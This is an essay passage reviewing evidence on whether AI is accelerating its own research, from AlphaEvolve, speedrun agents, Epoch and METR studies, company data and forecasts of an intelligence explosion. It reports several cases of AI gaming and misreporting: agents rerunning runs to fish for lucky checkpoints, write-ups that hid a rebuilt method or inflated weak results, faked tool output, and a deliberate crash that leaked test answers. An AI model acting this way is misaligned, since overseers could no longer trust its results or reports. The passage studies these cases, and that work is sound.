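AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has completed such a loop once. It prompts language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically, and builds further changes on the best ones. Whitfill and Wu mention that its discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. That model was Google's Gemini, which also proposes AlphaEvolve's changes.

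From this we can work out a rough reinvestment multiplier, in the same way as for the self-optimizing compiler. Suppose that making training 1% more efficient makes the next AlphaEvolve 1% more productive. The same search would then find an improvement of 1.01% instead of 1%. A gain of 1% has made possible a further 0.01%, so

k = 0.01%/1% = 0.01

and the whole series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.01), or about 1.01 times the first gain. A loop this weak adds almost nothing to what the first round achieved.

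The assumption about productivity is the weakest part of this estimate, because nobody has published a measurement of how much AlphaEvolve improved. If its output had risen by 5%, k would be 0.05. For k to reach 1, a 1% saving in training would have to double what the search finds, which is hard to believe. A larger first gain is a more plausible way to raise k. If AlphaEvolve could save 1% in each of twenty parts of the training process, k would be about 0.2, the same as for the compiler.

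The estimate also covers only one discovery. AI companies use AI in many other ways, and some of them may feed back more strongly. But even if each new model made another 1% gain possible (k = 1), efficiency would take about 70 rounds to double, and each round would have to wait for a new Gemini model. The field as a whole has improved 2.5-fold a year since GPT-2, which is a 1% gain about every four days.

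### Research loops on small training runs

Training a small model takes minutes, so an agent can test hundreds of ideas in a few days. In a loop called autoresearch, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent edit a training script, train a small model for five minutes and keep the edit if a single score improved. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the agent tried about 700 edits and kept 20. Together, those 20 edits cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%.

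AI agents can be compared with people on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. In one version, contestants may change only the optimiser and its settings, and the winner reaches a target loss in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company let two agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, work autonomously on this version for two weeks. They did about 10,000 training runs on 14,000 GPU-hours of idle computing and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

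The Claude agent's best results in its three main sessions were 3,100, 3,040 and 2,930 steps. It saved 60 steps between the first two sessions and 110 between the last two, but the larger gain is weak evidence that its own progress was speeding up. By the last session, people had overtaken the agents and published their methods, and the agent's final recipe relied heavily on those methods. In another session, where the rules required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

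The company therefore cut off internet access for its next experiment. It tested 18 models in 153 runs, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. By then the human record was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives the results after one day and at the end, so we can calculate how quickly the gains shrank.

| Model | Steps saved on the first day | Steps saved per day after that | Length of run in days |
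|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 37 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 66 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 75 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 23 | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 110 | 81 | 3.0 |

Fable 5 needed almost eight more days to save as many steps as it had on the first day. Most of the other models slowed down too, although Qwen3.8 Max saved more on its second day than on its first. The slowdown is probably somewhat smaller than it looks in the table, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs of a model and continued the one that was ahead after 24 hours. The first-day figures therefore include some good luck that was unlikely to last.

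The agents were improving the training of a small model that played no part in their own work, so nothing they found could make them better researchers. Their shrinking gains therefore don't show that a self-improvement loop would fade. They show the effect of β in Jones's equation, which is that progress slows for a fixed researcher as ideas get harder to find. A loop would have to make up for this by improving the researcher.

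Better researchers seem to make a large difference. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in at most 1,700 GPU-hours, without looking anything up. The two older models together used more than eight times as much computing and could copy other people's methods. Some of those methods may have been in Fable 5's training data, but changing the model clearly achieved more than running the old ones for longer. GPT-5.5, which took part in both experiments, got down to 2,950 steps in two weeks with the internet, but only to 3,234 in about a day without it.

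Progress since 2025 has been fast. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao found that the leading models of the time struggled to reproduce known speedrun records, even with detailed hints. By April 2026, four recent records on the speedrun leaderboard listed AI agents as contributors, according to METR (2026).

### Old ideas and new ones

None of Prime Intellect's 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, which were similar to published ones. The best models stood out for how they ran experiments. They repeated borderline tests, went back to rejected ideas after changing something else, and removed additions that no longer helped. Fable 5 saved 31 steps late in its run by retesting an old idea. Weaker models often gave up on an idea after one unlucky run or because of a bug in their own code.

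People have contributed deeper changes to the speedrun. The Muon optimiser came out of original research on the speedrun in October 2024 and cut training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, as *an apple picking model for ai r and d* notes. Developers have since used Muon to train large models such as Kimi K2.

Recombining known ideas can still be valuable. In a speedrun for image recognition, Fable 5 sped up training by starting with small images and enlarging them later. People had long used this technique on a larger image dataset, but none of the contest's public records had used it. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that the idea appeared in four of five runs. A model that has read most of the research literature could find many such gaps, and a self-improvement loop might make progress for some time by filling them. It would eventually run short of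 gaps to fill unless it also produced new ideas.

Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether the lack of new ideas came from the models or from the contest. A speedrun rewards small, quick gains, and an unfamiliar method usually needs a lot of tuning before it beats a polished one. Tests that require a new method or finding are better suited to this question.

### Asking AI to make a discovery

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test by Epoch AI. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a method for the later stages of training that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

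GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain when judged generously, but it made training much slower. For the same training time, and counting only changes within the rules, it achieved 15%. It also seemed to be based on existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve results. Both models reran almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

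Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper came out before the study was finished. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it didn't acknowledge in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so the models had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out.

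One method is a small sample, and SDPO is a demanding comparison because it is a published success. We don't know how often human researchers with the same 3,000 GPU-hours would have found something as good. The misleading write-ups are a problem either way. Unless people check the results, later rounds will build on gains that don't exist, but having to check every result would make human time the bottleneck.

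In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose questions that no program could score. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions.

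The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed directions similar to those the human researchers had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults along the way, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The human reviewers gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

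The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But these faults would be serious in anyone's work, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all of them when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the two questions. In Tadepalli's model, an AI like this would automate many research tasks, but people would still do the ones that require judgement, and those tasks would then determine how fast research progresses.

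Tests of newer models suggest that AI is improving quickly but unevenly. In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on a broader set of the organisation's tasks, including planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that both of those models and four others fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

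METR's results from the same month are more favourable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models usually match or beat skilled people at METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and are getting better at tasks that are hard to score. Time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a study of models released in the spring can be out of date by the autumn, and several models have already overtaken the one that wrote both rejected papers.

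### How these systems compare with EURISKO

| | EURISKO | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² | Training loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges a change | The program's own ratings, simulations and Lenat | Fixed coding tests | Held-out tests | Loss on unseen text |
| How many changes help | In mathematics, 11 valuable heuristics among 1,000 new concepts | No published rate | Seven accepted in eight days | 20 of about 700 in autoresearch |
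| What people do during the run | Prune every morning | Monitor | Nothing | From nothing to about 100 interventions |
| Whether gains carry over | To new rules of the same game | To other models and programming languages | To unseen tasks | To a model twice as deep in autoresearch |

The clearest advance is that most of the new systems keep the test out of the program's reach, whereas EURISKO's heuristics could edit their own ratings. Programs still try to get around it. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes faked the output of its tools, and in a contest called the Meta-Agent Challenge, an agent built a program that crashed on purpose because the error messages gave away the answers. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes both cases and adds that stronger models cheat more often and more subtly. AIDE² is an encouraging exception. The share of cases in which its research agent gamed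 a test fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had made this a goal. The share for the agent that people had built was 39%.

Even a test that an AI can't cheat can limit a self-improvement loop. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish, improvement slows or stalls. Something similar happened when EURISKO ran out of things to try in the game Traveller. To keep improving, the loop needs a supply of harder tests, as training on checkable answers does.

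The figures for how many changes help aren't directly comparable, because each system counts something different and modern agents base their changes on their own error logs rather than making them at random. They write a page of working code to fix what they find, whereas Lenat's program could seldom change even one word of a long heuristic without ruining it. Language models have therefore removed much of the obstacle that he and Brown described. But the ability to write such fixes comes from the model's training, so a loop that rewrites only the scaffold doesn't improve it.

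People still do some of the work that Lenat did each morning. Most of Prime Intellect's interventions in the first experiment were routine checks, but staff also stepped in when agents broke the rules, fixated on one method or needed a restart. The Claude agent kept stopping to ask for instructions, and once waited two and a half hours for a reply. One early message, which told the agents to keep improving after each record, had a large effect. The agents in that experiment rarely removed anything they had added, and a single thorough round of pruning saved about 20 steps. In the later experiment, the best models pruned their own recipes, under rules that the company had tightened because earlier models had abused them.

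The evidence that gains carry over to other tasks is better for the Darwin Gödel Machine than for EURISKO, with some qualifications. Its best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. But the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. Part of the measured improvement also came from choosing the agent that did best on a small sample. The final agent from the Polyglot run scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full set.

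In a self-improvement loop, gains have to carry over to making the next improvement. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) concludes that some systems have become better at this in limited settings, but that no study has shown reliable acceleration. Researchers could test directly whether agents get better at making improvements by giving the first and last agents from a self-improvement run the same new program to improve, with equal time and computing power. Repeating the test with agents from several points in the run would show whether each round added more to this ability than the one before.

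## What AI companies' records and outside measurements show

AI companies run the self-improvement loop at full scale, using their newest models to help build the next ones, but they don't run it as an experiment. Staff, chips and AI assistance all grow at once, no group works without AI for comparison, and the companies choose which numbers to release.

### What the companies report

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the number of lines, not their value. In a March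 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the newest model, as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic also tests how well Claude does research. It gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

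Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The best model of November 2025 scored 51%. Choosing moments when the researcher had gone wrong favoured the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. A fair comparison would sample moments at random, and its result would probably fall between the two.

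OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mostly measures how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026 they were running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its compute had grown a lot too. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Of the tasks they completed that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's staff believe agents are speeding up research, but the company expects overall progress to rise by less than these counts.

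Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The lab's internal index of model capability kept rising at a steady rate while AI wrote most of the lab's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

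A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He made the remark in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). His remark and the October finding could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a lot of the work that keeps the trend steady. The newest Gemini models may also have changed things since October. But the coverage gives no measurement to support his remark, so the October finding is the stronger evidence.

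### From faster coding to faster research

Google DeepMind's steady progress with mostly AI-written code is not very surprising, because a gain in coding gets smaller at each step toward a better model.

When AI writes 80% of the lines of code, the work gets done less than five times as fast, because people still have to decide what they want, explain it and check the result. Some of the code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't advance Anthropic's research by four years.

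Now suppose that coding really does become ten times faster, and that it takes up 40 of every 100 hours of an engineer's work. The coding now takes 4 hours and the other 60 hours are unchanged:

100/(60 + 40/10) = 100/64 ≈ 1.6

The engineer is about 1.6 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the figure would be only 1.7, because the engineer's other work would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. It already affects Anthropic, where Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so review has become a bottleneck.

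Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the chips, because they quickly offset about 85% of the drop with other models' training and experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, research speeds up only by the square root of the gain in labour. Finally, better algorithms are only one source of improvement in models, because companies also keep enlarging their training runs.

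| What gets faster | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Coding | 10 |
| An engineer's whole job, if 40% of it is coding | 1.56 |
| Research on algorithms, with experiment compute unchanged | 1.25 |
| Progress in model capability, if algorithms normally supply half of it | 1.13 |

The table's weights are only illustrative, but they show how a tenfold gain in coding could become a 13% gain in progress, which would be hard to see in noisy benchmark scores.

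Thomas Kwa of METR reasons in the other direction, from the amount of code to the speed of research. If engineers spend half their time coding and every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, instant coding would double both their research and their code. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either extra code has replaced other kinds of work or each line now contributes less. Kwa (2026) assumes that lines are as good and as concise as before, and under that assumption a researcher's effective output has more than doubled in all his models. A comment on Kwa's post describes how the assumption could fail. A team might test more ideas in code because testing has become easier, but find good ones about as often as before. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, but some of it may still not have been worth writing.

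### Trials and surveys of developers

The best-known reason to be wary of what developers say about their own speed is a randomised trial METR ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports a 20% slowdown with AI.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but it didn't produce a reliable estimate. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If they were the people AI helped most, the trial would underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR (2026) concluded that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026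 than a year earlier, but couldn't say by how much.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers said that AI made them about three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back to March 2025, they estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3 times. Developers in METR's first trial, which was under way that month, were slower with AI. The two groups did different work, but the difference suggests that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

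The 2025 slowdown no longer describes current AI tools, but it still matters for interpreting the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, because Cunningham and colleagues used that gain to estimate the strength of the loop. They spread it over the 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and got about 9% more productivity per point. Self-sustaining acceleration needs 15%. If the true gain was only twofold, the average drops to about 4%. But the gain per point may have risen recently. If nearly all of that twofold gain came with the last five points, each of them was worth about 15%, which would meet the threshold.

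### What the time-horizon trend can show

METR's time horizons measure what models can do, and they don't depend on people's impressions of how fast they themselves work. METR found that the horizons doubled every seven months up to early 2025, which is roughly a 3.3-fold increase a year. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase a year.

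The timing of this change doesn't fit a self-improvement loop well, although a working loop would produce this kind of change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's update for 2026, puts the end of the slower trend around 2024, when Claude Code didn't exist yet and Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code. The post already put growth at about tenfold a year, the same as the November figure. So time horizons began growing faster before AI did much of the work, and their growth doesn't seem to have sped up again during 2026, when AI's share of the work rose most.

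Reinforcement learning explains the timing better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible curves for each of four capability measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning. Companies used little compute for this training at first, so they could increase it very quickly for a while. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. Possible reasons include AI's help with research and growing budgets.

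Spending is the main alternative to the self-improvement loop as an explanation for accelerating AI progress. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If that revenue makes the supply of compute grow faster each year, models can improve faster each year even if AI contributes nothing to research. This loop through revenue would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing.

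The longest horizons are also hard to measure. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A loop might therefore do a growing share of the checkable work while people still had to choose what was worth testing.

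### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees there and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

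Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The estimate depends a good deal on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

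METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning. It also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

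Anthropic's public wording was more definite than its private view, which gives outsiders reason to want the details. In August the company said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that it had already passed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

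If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards through the steps in the table above. If algorithms normally supply between half and two thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, labour must then be 4 to 9 times as productive. Good ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that labour is now about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times, but METR's first trial gave reason to doubt self-reports of this kind.

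If Anthropic's compute for experiments had only followed its old trend, labour would have to become about six times as productive to make research 2.5 times as fast. With twice that much compute, labour would have to become only three times as productive. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. However, experiments use a separate part of the budget. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips, and that counting those chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

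Tadepalli uses a formula that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research compute 0.45. If both grew by the same factor, labour would supply 55% of the gain, measured in doublings, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%. The lower figure is more relevant to whether a software intelligence explosion could happen, because such an explosion has to work without extra chips. One could still credit AI with the whole effect if the extra chips were worth buying only because of AI.

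Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the findings make an explosion moderately more likely. They suggest that a modest rise in capability added a lot of research labour, which roughly doubled the pace of progress before compute became a serious limit. In Davidson's view, this rules out the strictest bottleneck models, in which extra labour could never speed up progress that much, though compute could still become a limit later. But if compute for experiments was also growing, it could explain some of the speedup. An accelerating loop would also require the pace to keep rising, and a single doubling doesn't show that it will. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

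### The numbers economists want

Many of these disagreements are mainly about a few numbers that AI companies could calculate from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, list the ones they most want published.

Outsiders can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of larger training runs without knowing how much compute companies have used to train models since 2024.

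They also want companies to break down their research spending into staff, data, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Research effort grows at the average of these inputs' growth rates, weighted by spending on each. In their rough calculation, effort and efficiency both triple every year, which gives a return to research of 1. The calculation leaves out most of the recent growth in AI labour, because nobody outside the companies knows what share of spending it accounts for. At OpenAI, the share of research compute that went to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now growing fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, the same calculation gives a return of about 0.7.

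Another request is for direct measures of what AI contributes, such as the share of technical advances it produces or how well it does on real training problems alone. Lines of code and hours of agent use are easier to count, but they leave out the steps where coding gains are lost.

Randomised trials would show how far labour can replace chips, but they are expensive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from more researchers alone but a lot from doubling both, compute would be the bottleneck. Their answers would still be opinions, but this question is more useful than asking people how productive they feel.

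Companies have commercial reasons to keep some of these numbers private. In a video for investors before its stock market listing (transcribed in Willison, 2026), Anthropic describes its rate of finding more efficient methods as an advantage rivals would struggle to copy. The company told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. OpenAI thinks AI companies should have to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement, but its own September report gives neither the growth of its algorithmic efficiency nor a breakdown of its research spending.

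## How forecasters weigh the evidence

AI companies keep most of the decisive numbers private, so forecasters have to combine incomplete evidence with judgement to predict where the self-improvement loop will lead. Even forecasters who have read much the same evidence reach very different answers. They often disagree about which past cases a self-improving AI resembles, a disagreement that predates language models.

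### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about intelligence explosions on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky read EURISKO as a loop with k below 1. He expected a stronger system to cross the threshold and then improve very fast, because it could redesign its own basic algorithms. He thought human history offered no precedent, since people had improved their tools and knowledge for thousands of years with brains that stayed practically the same.

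Hanson started from the history of economic growth. He estimated that growth sped up about 250-fold when farming replaced foraging and about 60-fold when industry replaced farming. Today's world economy doubles about every 15 years, so another jump in that range would make it double every three weeks to three months. Hanson therefore accepted that growth could become very fast, but he expected it to spread across many firms and countries, as it had before, while Yudkowsky thought a single project's AI might outgrow everyone else.

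Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what would count as evidence. In the comments under one of Yudkowsky's posts, Hanson said that almost anything can look unprecedented or familiar, depending on which abstractions we use to describe it. Earlier innovations had also opened new ways to grow, so he asked how similar those cases were to an AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky replied that we can't use a description too coarse to include the feedback loop to predict what the loop will do. He compared Hanson's method to extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere.

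Jones's equation partly reconciles the two men's views. It covers both the old economy, in which better technology slowly supported more researchers, and the new loop, in which better technology does the research. The two cases differ in how strongly and how quickly research labour responds to technology, and neither man had measurements of that response in 2008.

Hanson took his other argument from Lenat, who had concluded after EURISKO that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that a clever design couldn't make up for this. Hanson argued that if ability consists of a huge number of small pieces of knowledge, no single insight will set off an intelligence explosion, and a small project can't easily overtake a world that is producing and sharing the pieces. Yudkowsky put more weight on a few deep insights into how intelligence works, and had a low opinion of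 Cyc, the collection of knowledge that Lenat's team was entering by hand.

Language models have since given each of them some support. The models became useful only after learning from an enormous amount of text, which fits Lenat's view that knowledge was the missing ingredient. But they acquired that knowledge through a general training method, without programmers having to write it down as rules.

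Others in the thread raised objections that still come up. Phil Goetz argued that knowledge feeds on itself only when it spreads to new subjects. He said research on one subject, such as faster chips, gives logarithmic returns, so an AI that keeps studying how to improve itself would soon slow down. Yudkowsky asked him what, other than diminishing returns, could plausibly slow the AI, and why the AI wouldn't simply remove that obstacle. One candidate, from the more recent bottleneck models, is a shortage of chips for experiments, which better software alone might not remove. Hal Finney asked whether an AI that improved its own memory would get smarter or only faster, like the optimizing compiler.

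### How far one failure should move the odds

A probability calculation shows how little EURISKO can settle. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that strong AI systems can take off and that they can't. If they can't, EURISKO was certain to stall. If they can, EURISKO would still almost surely have stalled, say with a probability of 98%, because it was a weak program on a slow computer. After learning that it stalled, the probability that strong systems can take off is

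(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49.5%

EURISKO's failure lowers the estimate by half a percentage point. It does not support Yudkowsky's expectation that a stronger system would succeed, because his account and the view that every self-improvement loop fades both explain the failure.

The failure matters more to someone who thinks EURISKO met a general obstacle. Useful changes may become rare in any program that keeps modifying itself, however powerful. If strong systems can take off, this obstacle must be mild, and EURISKO would also have had a reasonable chance of continuing to improve. If that chance is set at 50% instead of 2%, the same calculation lowers the estimate from 50% to 33%.

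Whether other systems would face the same obstacle depends on why EURISKO stopped. Lenat and Brown blamed the difficulty of making small edits to long heuristics, which language models have largely overcome. Haase's requirement, that each round must leave something for the next to build on, applies to any loop. Even the stall is uncertain, since one commenter in the 2008 thread had heard that EURISKO never stopped on its own and that Lenat "got bored of babysitting it". If so, its record is even weaker evidence against take-off. A modern system that stalled despite vast knowledge and computing power would be much more informative, because a believer in take-off would have given it a better chance of succeeding.

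None of the main recent forecasts relies on EURISKO. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI and AI researcher Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, don't mention it. The other forecasters work from growth rates, benchmark scores, surveys and company data. Leaving EURISKO out is reasonable for anyone who thinks it was simply too weak.

### How fast progress would be after full automation

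Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen once AI could do all of an AI company's research. In their scenario, the number of chips stays fixed, but the company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much labour. They guess that software progress would at first speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. After that, the pace depends on r, which falls as software approaches a ceiling. They place that ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point, and call this range a "massive remaining uncertainty".

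They estimate about a 60% chance that the loop would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent overall pace, with about half coming from better software and half from more computing. In the simulation, all progress has to come from software, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement.

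Both forecasts depend mostly on the first jump in speed. To fit six years of software progress into one, software has to improve six times as fast. Davidson and Houlden spread the probability evenly over their range on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 60% of it above a sixfold speed-up and about 17% above 20-fold, the speed needed for ten years of progress. Both forecasts would therefore barely change if r stayed at 1 and software did not reach its ceiling. The first forecast is separate from their estimate, also about 60%, that progress would keep speeding up after the jump.

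The crucial assumption is therefore about how much research a company could do with abundant labour and no extra chips. Davidson and Houlden based it on surveys of researchers, a list of specific things the AIs could do, and a model with σ = 1, which sets no hard limit on what more labour can achieve. They describe their analysis as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers, but they rule out 30 years of progress in one year unless AI research changes fundamentally.

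Ho is more doubtful. He expects progress to speed up after full automation, but gives only about a 15% chance of software improving 100,000-fold within a year. That equals five years of progress at the tenfold yearly growth that Davidson and Houlden assume for software and computing together, and their results imply a 20% to 60% chance of that much progress in a year. Ho's estimate is lower mainly because he thinks many software gains appear only in larger training runs. If ideas that work well without extra computing are easy to find, he asks, why haven't researchers already found more of them? One could reply that nobody has searched with anything like 900 times the labour. Ho accepts that such a search might work and doesn't think the bottlenecks rule out an explosion.

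The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Davidson's separate note on compute bottlenecks gave a range of 10–40% for the same 100,000-fold gain, which includes Ho's 15%.

### When AI might take over the research

Other forecasters try to predict when the automation itself will happen. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025 and has revised its dates several times since. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), group member Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

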